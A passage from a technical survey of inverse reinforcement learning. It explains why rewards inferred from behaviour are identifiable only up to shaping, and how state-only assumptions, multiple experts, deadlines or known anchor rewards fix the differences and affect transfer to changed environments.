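because the probabilities add up to 1. So $v$ is consistent with $f$, but the proof also has to exclude any other value function that solves the same equations. Suppose one exists and exceeds $v$ by $\lambda g(s)$. Cao and colleagues show that in the state where $g$ is lowest, $g$ must be at least $\gamma$ times an average of $g$ over next states, and hence at least $\gamma$ times its own lowest value. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, the lowest value cannot be negative. The same argument in the state where $g$ is highest shows that the highest value cannot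 be positive. So $g$ is zero everywhere.

Counting gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. In each state the observer sees $k$ probabilities, but they add up to 1, so only $k - 1$ of them are independent. That leaves

$$nk - n(k-1) = n$$

free numbers, one for each state. With 100 states and 4 actions, the observer has 300 independent facts about 400 unknowns. One of the 100 free numbers is the harmless shift. The other 99 change how the rewards compare.

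Any two rewards in this family differ by a shaping term. If one comes from $v$ and the other from $w$, shaping the second with $P = w - v$ gives the first. Where the environment is random, the shaping term averages $P$ over next states. For a noisy agent with a known $\lambda$, the compatible rewards are therefore only the true reward and its shaped versions. For a perfect optimiser, other rewards are compatible too. For example, raising the reward for the Summit alone leaves the hiker's plan unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell's converse doesn't exclude such changes, because it concerns changes that preserve optimal policies in every environment. Skalse and colleagues extend their result by describing all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of one particular task.

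The table applies Cao and colleagues' formula to the two-state agent with $\lambda = 0.5$, for four choices of $v$. The last column compares the two states when the next state is the same, for example staying in B with switching from A to B.

| $v(A)$, $v(B)$ | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch | Reward in B minus reward in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.31, 2.31 (true values) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
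| 1.31, −1.69 (shaped as above) | 0 | 2 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| 0, 0 | −0.66 | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.66 | 0 |
| 0.44, 0.64 | −0.44 | −0.04 | 0.16 | −0.24 | 0.2 |

All four rows predict the same behaviour. In state A the agent's choices fix only a sum:

$$\underbrace{f(A,\text{switch}) - f(A,\text{stay})}_{\text{immediate}} + \underbrace{0.5\,\big(v(B) - v(A)\big)}_{\text{future}} = 0.5$$

The four rows split this 0.5 into an immediate part and a future part as 0 + 0.5, 2 − 1.5, 0.5 + 0 and 0.4 + 0.1. Cao and colleagues think the fundamental difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning is separating the two parts.

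### Deadlines, continuous states and unvisited states

The ambiguity also arises outside the simple setting with a finite list of states and a process that never ends. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a more general result for a process that stops after a fixed number of steps. The reward can change from step to step, and states and actions can be continuous, like the position of a robot arm. The agent again maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising.

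For any reward $r$ and any change $h$ to it, $r$ and $r + h$ lead to the same distribution over whole trajectories if and only if $h$ is the sum of potential shaping and a change that affects only state-action pairs with probability zero. The potential can vary with time and is zero once the process has stopped. As an example of the second part, if no path led to a certain valley, an observer of the hiker could give the valley any reward.

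They also offer a test that doesn't require finding the potential. The test treats $h$ as the only reward and asks whether, under the agent's policy, any action the agent might take would have an advantage over the others. If none would, behaviour does not reveal $h$. In the two-state example, the shaping adds 0 and 2 to the actions in A, and −2 and −4 to those in B. Starting from A, an agent with only these rewards would get a total of 0 if it stayed there for ever, and also $2 - 2 = 0$ if it switched and then stayed in B. Starting from B, every plan gives −4, so no action has an advantage in either state.

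The "fast rates" in the title refer to how quickly estimates improve with data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance to a wall, and show that the squared error in the weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of recorded trajectories. But they measure the error from the best-fitting weights and assume that no two sets of weights lead to the same behaviour. If the features allow shaping, that assumption fails, and the data can determine only a group of equivalent weights, however fast the estimator is.

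### How algorithms choose one reward

Users generally want one reward function, so an algorithm needs a rule for choosing among those that fit. The simplest is to set $v$ to zero, which leaves $f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s)$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this the myopic reward, because every state then has a future value of zero and the agent has no reason to look ahead. According to Cao and colleagues, many maximum entropy methods tacitly assume such an agent, with $\lambda = 1$. In the two-state world, the rule gives the third row of the table, where being in B is no better than being in A and the agent's preference for B is represented entirely as a reward for going there.

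Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a different rule, based on least squares. The rule picks the compatible reward function with the smallest average squared reward, where each state and action is weighted by how often the agent is in that state and takes that action. Exactly one function has the smallest average. The method estimates the policy from the record, takes $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the estimated probabilities, and then adds the shaping that minimises this average.

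In the two-state world, staying in B makes up 53% of the agent's steps, each kind of switch 20%, and staying in A 7%. With these weights, the least-squares rule gives the last row of the table, where B is better than A by 0.2, a fifth of the true difference. With a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the same rule would put the difference at about 0.45, although the agent's true rewards would not have changed.

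Belomestny and colleagues prove that, as the record grows, their estimate converges to the least-squares reward rather than the true one. If the true policy belongs to the class of policies they fit and they add no penalty term, the squared distance to the least-squares reward falls roughly in proportion to one over the length of the record. In the example, more data would bring the estimated difference closer to 0.2, not to the true value of 1. Belomestny and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the rule as selecting a representative of the compatible rewards, which does not by itself remove the ambiguity.

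*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes its widest-margin rule for perfect optimisers with state-only rewards. Restricting the reward to states rules out the reversal in the two-state example, but a perfect optimiser's behaviour reveals so little about the reward that the rule still has to choose differences the behaviour doesn't determine. If the agent in the three-state world, with rewards of 10, 12 and 16 for A, B and C, makes no mistakes, it always goes to C. When rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the rule gives C a reward of 1 and both A and B a reward of −1.

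B's true reward is a third of the way from A's to C's. The tie between A and B comes entirely from the rule, since the agent never makes a choice that would compare them. The rule would give the same three numbers if the true rewards were 10, 15 and 16, or 12, 10 and 16. Brown University's slides mention an optional penalty on the size of the rewards, for users who want most of them to be zero. With a moderate penalty, the recovered rewards become 0, 0 and 1, so A and B are still tied.

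This objection does not matter for imitation in the same environment, because all the compatible rewards predict the same choices. It matters when someone interprets the recovered rewards as the agent's likes and dislikes. A difference in reward between two states may reflect the algorithm's convention, and an observer with only the output cannot tell how much of the difference does.

It is safer to use the output to compare routes with the same start state, end state and number of steps, since shaping adds the same amount to each. From A, the two-state agent can reach B by waiting one step and then switching, or by switching at once and then staying in B. The second route earns 0.5 more under all four rewards in the table. Given the noise level, that advantage is a fact about the agent, whereas the 0.2 by which B exceeds A in the last row comes from the least-squares rule.

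## What further information fixes the differences

A noisy agent's choices leave several numbers in the reward undetermined. To recover the differences in reward, an observer has to fix all of these except the shift. The observer can do this by assuming that rewards don't depend on actions, by watching behaviour in a second environment, under a second discount factor or as a deadline approaches, or by knowing some of the rewards in advance. Each method works only under certain conditions, and with noisy agents the observer still has to know $\lambda$.

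### Rewards that depend only on the state

A state-only reward drops out of the comparison between actions, so the agent's whole preference must come from the future. For any two actions $a$ and $b$ in the same state, the formula for the compatible rewards then gives

$$\lambda \log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)} = \gamma\left[\sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s') - \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,b)\,v(s')\right]$$

The observer knows the left side of the equation, so every choice gives a difference in future value. Take the agent that moves between A and B, which have rewards of 0 and 1, with a discount factor of 0.5 and $\lambda = 0.5$. Its log-odds for B are 1, so $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5 \times (v(B) - v(A))$, and B's value is 1 higher than A's. Only the true explanation, of the four in the previous section, has that difference in values.

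Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain a policy if and only if some $v$ solves all these equations. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so an observer can sometimes refute the assumption that the reward is state-only. In the two-state world, the observer can measure $v(B) - v(A)$ from the choices in A and again from the choices in B. If the agent disliked switching, the two measurements would differ. But matching measurements don't prove the assumption, because an agent whose true rewards were the shaped ones (0 and 2 in A, −1 and −3 in B) would also produce them. If no $v$ fits exactly, Cao and colleagues suggest the least-squares solution, which in a sense makes the reward depend on actions as little as possible.

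A solution may also not be unique. The observer can recover all the differences only if no non-constant $v$ makes all the actions in each state lead to the same expected $v$. For deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues restate this as a condition one can check on a map of the possible moves. They call two states linked if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The observer can recover state-only rewards up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. The hiker's states are all linked, since Camp leads to Camp or Slope, and Slope leads to Slope or Summit.

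An example of a world that fails is one where an animal spends each day in a meadow or a wood and each night in a den or a barn. Every day state can lead to either night state, and every night state to either day state. The meadow and the wood are linked, and so are the den and the barn, but no day state is linked to a night state. The table shows an example of adding $c$ to both day rewards and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from both night rewards, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $c = 2$.

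| Reward | Meadow (day) | Wood (day) | Den (night) | Barn (night) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Changed | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A day followed by a night adds $c - \gamma \times c/\gamma = 0$ to the discounted total, so the animal makes the same choices as before, even though its true rewards are higher at night and the changed ones are higher by day. The observer can learn that the meadow's reward is 2 higher than the wood's and the den's is 1 higher than the barn's, but not how any day state compares with any night state. Adding any number to the day rewards and any other number to the night rewards would also leave the animal's choices the same, since it can't choose whether night follows day. (The pair $c$ and $-c/\gamma$ also leaves the value of the day states unchanged.) If the animal could sleep through the day in its den, the den would lead to itself as well as to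 the meadow and the wood, which would link all four states.

When transitions are random, linked states are no longer enough. Suppose an agent has rewards of 10, 12 and 16 for A, B and C, and in every state it can only go to B for certain or take an even chance of A or C. Every state is linked to every other, but the agent's choices reveal only that the average reward of A and C exceeds the reward of B by $13 - 12 = 1$, which is also true of rewards of 10, 9 and 10. Cao and colleagues require each state to have at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as there are possible next states. This example has three possible next states but only two actions. A third action that led straight to C would satisfy the condition.

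Cao and colleagues present their condition as a correction of one by Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), who did not state precisely what role the choice of actions plays. On some readings, the earlier condition is too weak. For example, in a world with a single action that might lead to any state, all states are linked, yet the observer learns nothing from watching the agent.

The 2018 condition came with an algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a policy learning to imitate it. The algorithm scores each step by $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$, where $g$ is meant to recover the reward and $h$ to absorb any shaping. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, all states are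 linked, and training reaches the exact equilibrium at which the classifier can do no better than guess. In a random environment that equilibrium may be unattainable, because the score depends on the next state that occurred, while the agent's choice depends on an average over possible next states.

### A second environment or discount factor

Amin and Singh let the observer run experiments, such as putting a mouse in a series of mazes or asking a driver to cross several kinds of terrain. They assume that the agent optimises perfectly and that its reward depends only on the state. Each observed policy gives linear inequalities that the reward must satisfy, and a reward remains possible only if it satisfies the inequalities from every experiment.

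Such experiments can narrow the spacing quickly. If the agent with rewards of 10, 12 and 16 must choose at every step between B for certain and a lottery that gives C with probability $p$ and A otherwise, it prefers the lottery whenever $p$ is above 1/3. An observer can find this threshold by trying 1/2, where the agent gambles, then 1/4, where it takes B, then 3/8, and so on, halving the interval each time. With ten experiments, the observer can locate B's reward to within about a thousandth of the distance between A's and C's. Amin and Singh show that an observer who may choose any transition probabilities can recover the reward up to shift and scale with a small number of experiments. If the observer must choose from a fixed list of environments, they recommend always picking the one expected to reveal the most, and show that this is close to the best strategy.

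A noisy agent gives more away, because the strength of its preference is visible. With an even lottery, its choices reveal that the average of A and C exceeds B by 1. With a lottery that gives C only a quarter of the time, they reveal that the lottery is worth 0.5 less than B. Writing $x$ for B's reward minus A's and $y$ for C's minus A's, the observer has

$$\tfrac{1}{2}y - x = 1, \qquad \tfrac{1}{4}y - x = -0.5$$

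and so $y = 6$ and $x = 2$, which are the true differences. Neither environment was enough alone.

Cao and colleagues drop the assumption that rewards depend only on the state. They consider two agents with the same reward function $f(s,a)$ and different transition probabilities, different discount factors, or both. Each agent's policy gives an expression for $f$ that contains that agent's unknown values, $v_1$ or $v_2$. Setting the two expressions equal removes $f$:

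$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi_1(a|s)}{\pi_2(a|s)} = \gamma_1\sum_{s'}T_1(s'|s,a)\,v_1(s') - \gamma_2\sum_{s'}T_2(s'|s,a)\,v_2(s') - \big(v_1(s)-v_2(s)\big)$$

(The printed version mistakenly has the first agent's value in both sums.) This is one linear equation for each state and action, with two unknowns for each state. Adding suitable constants to $v_1$ and $v_2$ does not change the right side. If at least one of the two value functions is constant in every solution of the equations with zero on the left, then the observer either can recover the rewards up to a constant or finds that no shared reward fits both agents.

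Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found this condition hard to check and replaced it with an equivalent one. They put the coefficients in a matrix with a row for each state and action and a column for each unknown value. With $|S|$ states there are $2|S|$ columns, and the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of the matrix is $2|S| - 1$. The rank is one less than the number of columns because the constant shift remains unknown. A third agent adds $|S|$ unknowns and more equations, which raises the required rank to $3|S| - 1$. Adding a third agent can help when the first two environments leave the same comparison undetermined.

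Random environments seem to meet the condition easily. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 of them, each with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was always 35, as required. They also tested a grid of 100 squares on which a move sometimes goes to a random neighbouring square instead. They could recover the reward up to a constant by observing two experts, one where this happened 20% of the time and another where it happened 40% of the time.

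Changing only the discount factor was enough on that grid too. The reason is that a more patient agent gives more weight to the future while its immediate rewards stay the same, so the change in its choices isolates the future part. Let a second agent in the two-state world have the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5. For the first agent, going to B is worth 0.5 more than going to A, and for the second it is worth 0.9 more. Both choose B equally often from either state, and in that case the equations give them the same difference in values, $d = v(B) - v(A)$. If $u$ is the immediate advantage of choosing B from A, then

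$$u + 0.5d = 0.5, \qquad u + 0.9d = 0.9$$

so $d = 1$ and $u = 0$. The agent gets nothing for the act of going to B. The formula for the compatible rewards then makes staying in B worth 1 more than staying in A, as it should be. Nobody had to assume that rewards were independent of actions.

Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors in one environment suffice under exactly the condition that Cao and colleagues gave for state-only rewards, so the day-and-night world fails here as well. Time of day, like weather, is an exogenous variable, which means that the agent's actions don't affect how it changes. The hiker may love sunshine, but their choice of route can't reveal this because it doesn't affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that when there is such a variable, the reward can't be identified from any number of experts, even if the variable's dynamics differ between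 their environments.

In the finance example, a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity changes independently of its decisions. The model has 400 states, so the matrix should have rank 799, but its rank was only 552. The problem disappeared when the reward was assumed to be a weighted sum of three known quantities: the firm's output, its remaining capital and its investment. The enlarged matrix then had full rank, and the data determined even the reward's additive constant, because no weighted sum of those three quantities equals a nonzero constant everywhere.

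All of this assumes that the agents want the same things. Suppose the more patient agent in the two-state world gets 2 per step in B rather than 1. It then values going to B 1.8 more than going to A. The same equations give $d = 3.25$, and staying in B appears to be worth 2.125 more than staying in A. The resulting reward function explains both agents' choices perfectly, although the true difference is 1 for one agent and 2 for the other. Watching one agent before and after its environment changes, as Rolland and colleagues suggest, makes the assumption more plausible, provided its preferences stay fixed.

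### When small errors become large

The rank condition is either true or false, but the information it certifies can be almost worthless. The two-state world satisfies it with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and also with 0.5 and 0.51. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two agents' measured advantages of going to B, the observer computes

$$d = \frac{g_2 - g_1}{\gamma_2 - \gamma_1}$$

and any error in $g_2$ gets divided by the difference between the discount factors. The table shows an error of 0.02, with everything else known exactly.

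| Second discount factor | True share of choices for B | Estimated share | Recovered $d$ (true value 1) | Recovered reward difference (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85.8% | 86.3% | 1.05 | 1.025 |
| 0.51 | 73.5% | 74.3% | 3 | 2 |

In the second row, an error of less than one percentage point doubles the estimated reward difference. An equal error in the other direction would reduce the estimate to 0, and one twice as large would reduce it to −1, so the agent would seem to prefer staying in A. To estimate the reward difference with a standard error of 0.1, the observer needs about 320 choices from the second agent if its discount factor is 0.9, and about 320,000 if it is 0.51.

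This happens because some large changes in the unknown values barely affect the predicted choices when two environments are nearly alike. A tiny change in the observed choices then requires a large change in the values. Cao and colleagues measure this sensitivity by the singular values of the matrix, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks changes in different directions. The smallest is always zero because of the shift, so the relevant ratio is that of the largest to the second smallest, which is 7.5 for the first row of the table and 251 for the second. They expect the same issue in their other uniqueness results. Rare actions make it worse because the equations use logarithms, so mistaking a frequency of 0.5% for 1% produces the same error as mistaking 40% for 80%.

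Errors in the estimated transition probabilities can make the rank look sufficient when it isn't. Rolland and colleagues show that if each estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, the true rank is sufficient as long as the second smallest singular value (they call it an eigenvalue) of the matrix built from these estimates exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2|A|}\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. In the two-state world, this allows an $\epsilon$ of up to about 0.18 with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, but only about 0.009 with 0.5 and 0.51. Passing the test shows only that a unique answer exists, not that the observer's estimate is close to it.

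### Agents with a deadline

One agent in one environment can be enough if the process stops at a known time. With one choice left, the agent has almost no future to consider, and with two left it has a little more. Comparing its behavior at these two points serves the same purpose as the second discount factor above.

Suppose the agent in the two-state world makes two choices and then stops, with no reward for where it ends up. At the last choice, staying and switching earn the same, so it picks each half the time. At the choice before, reaching B is worth $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ more than reaching A, and it picks B 73% of the time. Working backwards, an observer can infer from the even split that neither action has an immediate advantage, and then from the 73% that B's reward is 1 higher than A's. An agent with the shaped rewards would instead pick B 98% of the time at the last choice, to collect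 the bonus for switching there or avoid the cost of leaving.

Kim and colleagues (2021) established a result of this kind for deterministic environments with no final reward, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random transitions and any known final reward. They assume that the reward for each state and action is the same at every step, and they state two further conditions. First, there must be a single step, just before the deadline, at which the agent could be in any of the states. Second, the available action sequences must differ enough in how much time the agent spends in each state. More exactly, each sequence gives a list of expected discounted visits to the $|S|$ states, and $|S|$ of these lists must be linearly independent. If the first condition holds and the second doesn't, the ambiguity remains.

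In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within $d$ steps, a deadline of $d + 1$ choices is enough to fix the differences. That is two choices for the two-state world and three for the hiker starting at Camp. A deadline again doesn't fix the differences in the day-and-night world, because the step number determines whether it is day or night.

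The method requires the observer to assume the correct final reward. An agent with the shaped rewards and a final reward of −4 for ending in B and 0 for ending in A would behave at every step like an agent with the true rewards and no final reward. An observer who wrongly assumed that there was no final reward would mistake the first agent for the second. The observer also has to see many complete runs rather than one long one, because the policy changes as the deadline approaches.

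### Known rewards as anchors

Economists found the same ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice models, which they use to infer preferences from sequences of decisions. In these models the agent always takes its best action, but its reward includes random shocks that the observer can't see. Kang shows that, under the usual assumption about the shocks, the choice probabilities are identical to those of the maximum causal entropy model.

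The economists' usual solution is to fix the reward of one action in every state. In Rust's 1987 model of the decision to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and Kang explains that the cost of a new one is part of the model's specification rather than something to estimate. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the proof that this is enough. If $a_s$ is the anchor action in state $s$ and $r_s$ its known reward, the formula for the compatible rewards becomes

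$$v(s) = r_s - \lambda\log\pi(a_s|s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a_s)\,v(s')$$

This is the usual equation for the value of always taking the anchor action, with $r_s - \lambda\log\pi(a_s|s)$ in place of the reward. It has exactly one solution because $\gamma$ is below 1. Once the observer has $v$, the formula gives every other reward. In the two-state world, an observer who knows that staying earns 0 in A and 1 in B can solve for the true values, $v(A) = 1.31$ and $v(B) = 2.31$, and then compute the correct rewards for switching.

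The anchor need not be a single action. If the observer knows that some policy $\rho$ has an average reward of zero in each state, averaging the formula over that policy's actions gives

$$v(s) = \sum_a \rho(a|s)\left[-\lambda\log\pi(a|s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\right]$$

which again has exactly one solution. Taking the same action every time is the special case. The general version helps when no one action has a known reward but some mixture does.

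Analysts often set the anchor's reward to zero in every state by convention. Kang calls this assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) calls it "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

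The two-state world supports Rawat and Rust. Setting the reward for staying to zero in both states gives the following:

| Reward | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recovered with staying set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The recovered rewards predict every choice, but they make the agent seem to care about moving to B and not about being there. Kang is right that any observed policy fits some reward function with this anchor. But choosing a zero point for the whole reward function takes only one number, and the convention sets one for each state. With 100 states, the other 99 numbers assume that the anchor action is exactly as good for the agent in each of those states as in the first. The convention is harmless only if those assumptions are true, in which case the recovered rewards differ from the true ones by the same constant in every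 state. This is plausible for bus engines if a new engine costs the same whatever the mileage of the old one. In the two-state world, using staying put as the anchor assumes away the difference that the observer wants to measure.

The agent's choices also cannot show that an anchor is false. Rawat and Rust point out that the anchors leave exactly as many unknown rewards as there are independent choice probabilities, so no equation is left over to test the anchors. State-only rewards or two environments can leave such an equation. Evidence for an anchor has to come from another source, such as the invoice for the engine.

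## Whether the recovered reward works in a changed environment

The main practical reason to want the right differences between rewards is to predict or plan behaviour in a setting nobody has observed yet. Rolland and colleagues give the example of an economist who wants to know how investors would react to a tax on financial transactions. An engineer may want a robot trained in a simulator to work in a real building. Rewards that predict the same choices in the original environment can predict different ones once the environment changes.

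### Swapping the controls

The two-state agent from earlier has true rewards of 0 in A and 1 in B and a discount factor of 0.5. Its shaped table gives 0 for staying and 2 for switching in A, and −1 for staying and −3 for switching in B. Suppose someone rewires the controls in A so that "switch" keeps the agent in A and "stay" takes it to B. The controls in B work as before.

A planner that uses the shaped table now presses "switch" in A forever, because this appears to earn 2 per step. The true return is 0, while going to B and staying there would have earned $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. The table below compares this plan with those from other rewards. The last two rows use the rewards that the myopic and least-squares rules would give.

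| Reward used for planning | Worth of remaining in A | Worth of going to B and staying | Plan | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (0 in A, 1 in B) | 0 | 1 | Go to B | 1 |
| Positive affine copy (10 in A, 30 in B) | 20 | 40 | Go to B | 1 |
| Shaped table | 4 | −1 | Remain in A | 0 |
| Myopic | −0.31 | −0.81 | Remain in A | 0 |
| Least squares | −0.08 | −0.28 | Remain in A | 0 |

The affine copy gives the right plan even though its zero and unit are wrong. The other three rewards fit the original behaviour perfectly but give the wrong plan in the changed environment. For any reward that fits, the planner goes to B only if the value assigned to B exceeds the value assigned to A by more than 1/3. The true gap is 1, but the least-squares rule gives a gap of 0.2, so the planner does not go to B.

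Predictions go wrong in the same way. An agent with the true rewards and a noise level of 0.5 would learn the new controls and still go to B 73% of the time. The shaped table predicts that it would go to B less than 0.1% of the time.

### Where the shaping is stored

The potential in this example is 0 in A and 4 in B, so a step from A to B carries a shaping term of $0.5 \times 4 - 0 = 2$. The table stores that 2 under the "switch" button because "switch" led to B while the observer was watching. After the rewiring, the button leads to A and the term should be zero, but the table still gives 2. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017 preprint, published 2018) describes the general problem. A reward defined on states and actions can include a shaping term only by fixing in advance where each action leads, so the term stops cancelling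 when the action leads somewhere else.

The observer can avoid this by attaching rewards to the state the agent reaches. The shaped rewards are then 0 for remaining in A, 2 for moving from A to B, −1 for remaining in B and −3 for moving back, whichever button the agent presses. After the rewiring, going to B and staying there is worth $2 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 1$ and remaining in A is worth 0, so the planner goes to B. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove more generally that two reward functions rank all probability distributions over trajectories from the same starting state identically if and only if they differ by potential shaping and a positive scale. Shaping of this kind therefore leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the transition probabilities are.

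When rewards depend on the next state, shaping is not the only ambiguity. The observer never saw the agent press "switch" in A and stay there. If the reward can depend on the button as well as the next state, the reward for that event could be anything.

Random transitions create a subtler version of this gap, because the agent's choices depend only on the average reward over the possible next states. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they give the agent the same incentive to try to go right. On a grid without slipping, the first function still rewards going right, but the second penalises it.

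They prove that if the new transition probabilities differ even slightly from the old ones in any state, a reward recovered from the behaviour isn't guaranteed to give the right optimal policies in the new environment. The proof requires that rewards be allowed to depend on the next state. If the true reward depends only on the state and action, this source of ambiguity disappears, but the example with swapped controls shows that shaping included in the reward for an action can still produce a bad plan.

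### A different discount factor

Attaching the shaping to the next state does not help if the agent's patience changes. Suppose the observer recovers a reward under a discount factor $\gamma_1$ and a planner uses it with $\gamma_2$. The shaping then adds the following total along a route:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_2^t\big[\gamma_1P(s_{t+1})-P(s_t)\big] = -P(s_0) + (\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_2^t P(s_{t+1})$$

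If the discount factors are equal, the last term vanishes and leaves only $-P(s_0)$, which does not affect the optimal policy. Otherwise, each arrival in a state $s'$ adds an extra reward of $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)P(s')$, so the total extra reward depends on the route.

If the discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the two-state world with its original controls, each arrival in B carries an extra $-0.4 \times 4 = -1.6$, which outweighs the true reward of 1 that follows a step later. Going to B and staying there would earn 9, but it appears to be worth $2 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -7$, so the planner stays in A for a return of 0.

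Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for every model of choice in which shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, including the perfect optimiser and both versions of the noisy-choice model. If the two discount factors differ, and in at least one state the agent's action affects where it goes next, then a reward inferred from behaviour under the first discount factor isn't guaranteed to give the right optimal policies under the second. They also prove that the rewards compatible with that behaviour can be as far apart as possible on a measure of how differently two rewards rank policies.

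Both theorems hold however close the discount factors are, but they describe the worst case rather than how often recovered rewards fail. A small change is usually less harmful. If the discount factor rises only from 0.5 to 0.51, a potential of 4 in B produces a penalty of 0.04 per arrival and does no harm. A potential of 60 would produce a penalty of 0.6, enough to keep the planner in A, and the original behaviour does not rule out a potential that large. But a planner who has good reason to think the rewards are moderate in size can rule it out and tolerate a small change.

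Restricting the possible rewards can also remove the problem. Skalse and Abate mention the class of reward functions that reward only a single transition, no two of which differ by shaping. They warn that such a restriction helps only if the true reward is in the class. Likewise, assuming state-only rewards helps only if the true reward depends only on the state.

### Transfer experiments from 2017

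Fu and colleagues built their algorithm around the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. They call a recovered reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all the transition probabilities of interest. A state-only reward recovered up to a constant meets this definition.

They also state a converse, that a reward can be disentangled for all transition probabilities only if it depends on the state alone. This is right for rewards that depend on the state and action, because in an environment where every action leads to the same place, any difference in reward between actions would determine which action is best. But it is too strong for rewards that depend on the next state, such as the shaped rewards for moving between A and B, which give the right plan under any controls.

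The experiments were all simulations. Fu and colleagues trained an expert on a known reward, hid that reward from the algorithms, and used the rewards the algorithms recovered to train a new policy in a changed environment. In small random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. After the transition probabilities changed, the state-only version of the algorithm led to optimal performance, while the version whose reward depended on both state and action did only slightly better than random choice.

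Two larger tasks had continuous states. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after the wall moved, blocking the old route round the left and forcing the point to go round the right. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run with four working legs and then had to move forward after the experimenters shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives mean scores over five runs; higher is better. GAN-GCL is a rival method that scores whole trajectories, and GAIL imitates the expert's policy without recovering a reward.

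| Method | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL, old policy reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |

The state-only reward covered 99% of the distance between the worst and best scores in the maze, and about half with the ant. The state-action reward did no better in the maze than reusing the old policy. The ant learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs, a gait the expert had never shown.

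Two tasks with five runs each are a small test, and the state-only restriction was not enough by itself. GAN-GCL failed with it too, and according to Fu and colleagues, that method did poorly even in the original tasks. The restriction can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840 without any transfer.

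The 2017 algorithm does less well in more recent comparisons. Wizwand's page of collected benchmark results, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped*, lists a transfer test from May 2026 in which the algorithm has a normalised score of 6, against 96 for a newer method called TRIRL. The listing doesn't give the number of runs, so it is weak evidence about the size of the gap. Gui, Banerjee and Doshi (2026) instead train separate networks to represent the dynamics and the goal. They report that their method transfers from a few examples to new combinations of the two in simulated control tasks.

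### Generalising without full identification

A planner may not need all the differences between rewards. In the day-and-night world, rewards of 5, 3, 2 and 1 for the meadow, wood, den and barn explained the animal's behaviour as well as the true rewards of 3, 1, 6 and 5. If a flood cuts the path from the meadow to the den, both sets of rewards still give the same plan, because day and night still alternate and the difference between the sets still cancels.

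Now suppose the animal can sleep through the day in the den. If it starts there, staying forever is worth $6/(1-0.5) = 12$ under the true rewards, and alternating between den and meadow is worth 10, so the animal should stay. Under the other rewards, staying is worth 4 and alternating is worth 6, so a planner would send it out. The new option requires comparing day with night, and the old behaviour gave no information about that comparison.

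Rolland and colleagues turned this idea into an exact test for noisy agents with a shared reward. Let $M_{12}$ be the matrix they use to check whether two observed experts identify the reward, and let $M_{123}$ be the enlarged matrix for those two experts and a third in the new environment. Every reward that fits the first two experts leads to an optimal policy in the new environment if and only if

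$$\operatorname{rank} M_{123} = \operatorname{rank} M_{12} + |S|$$

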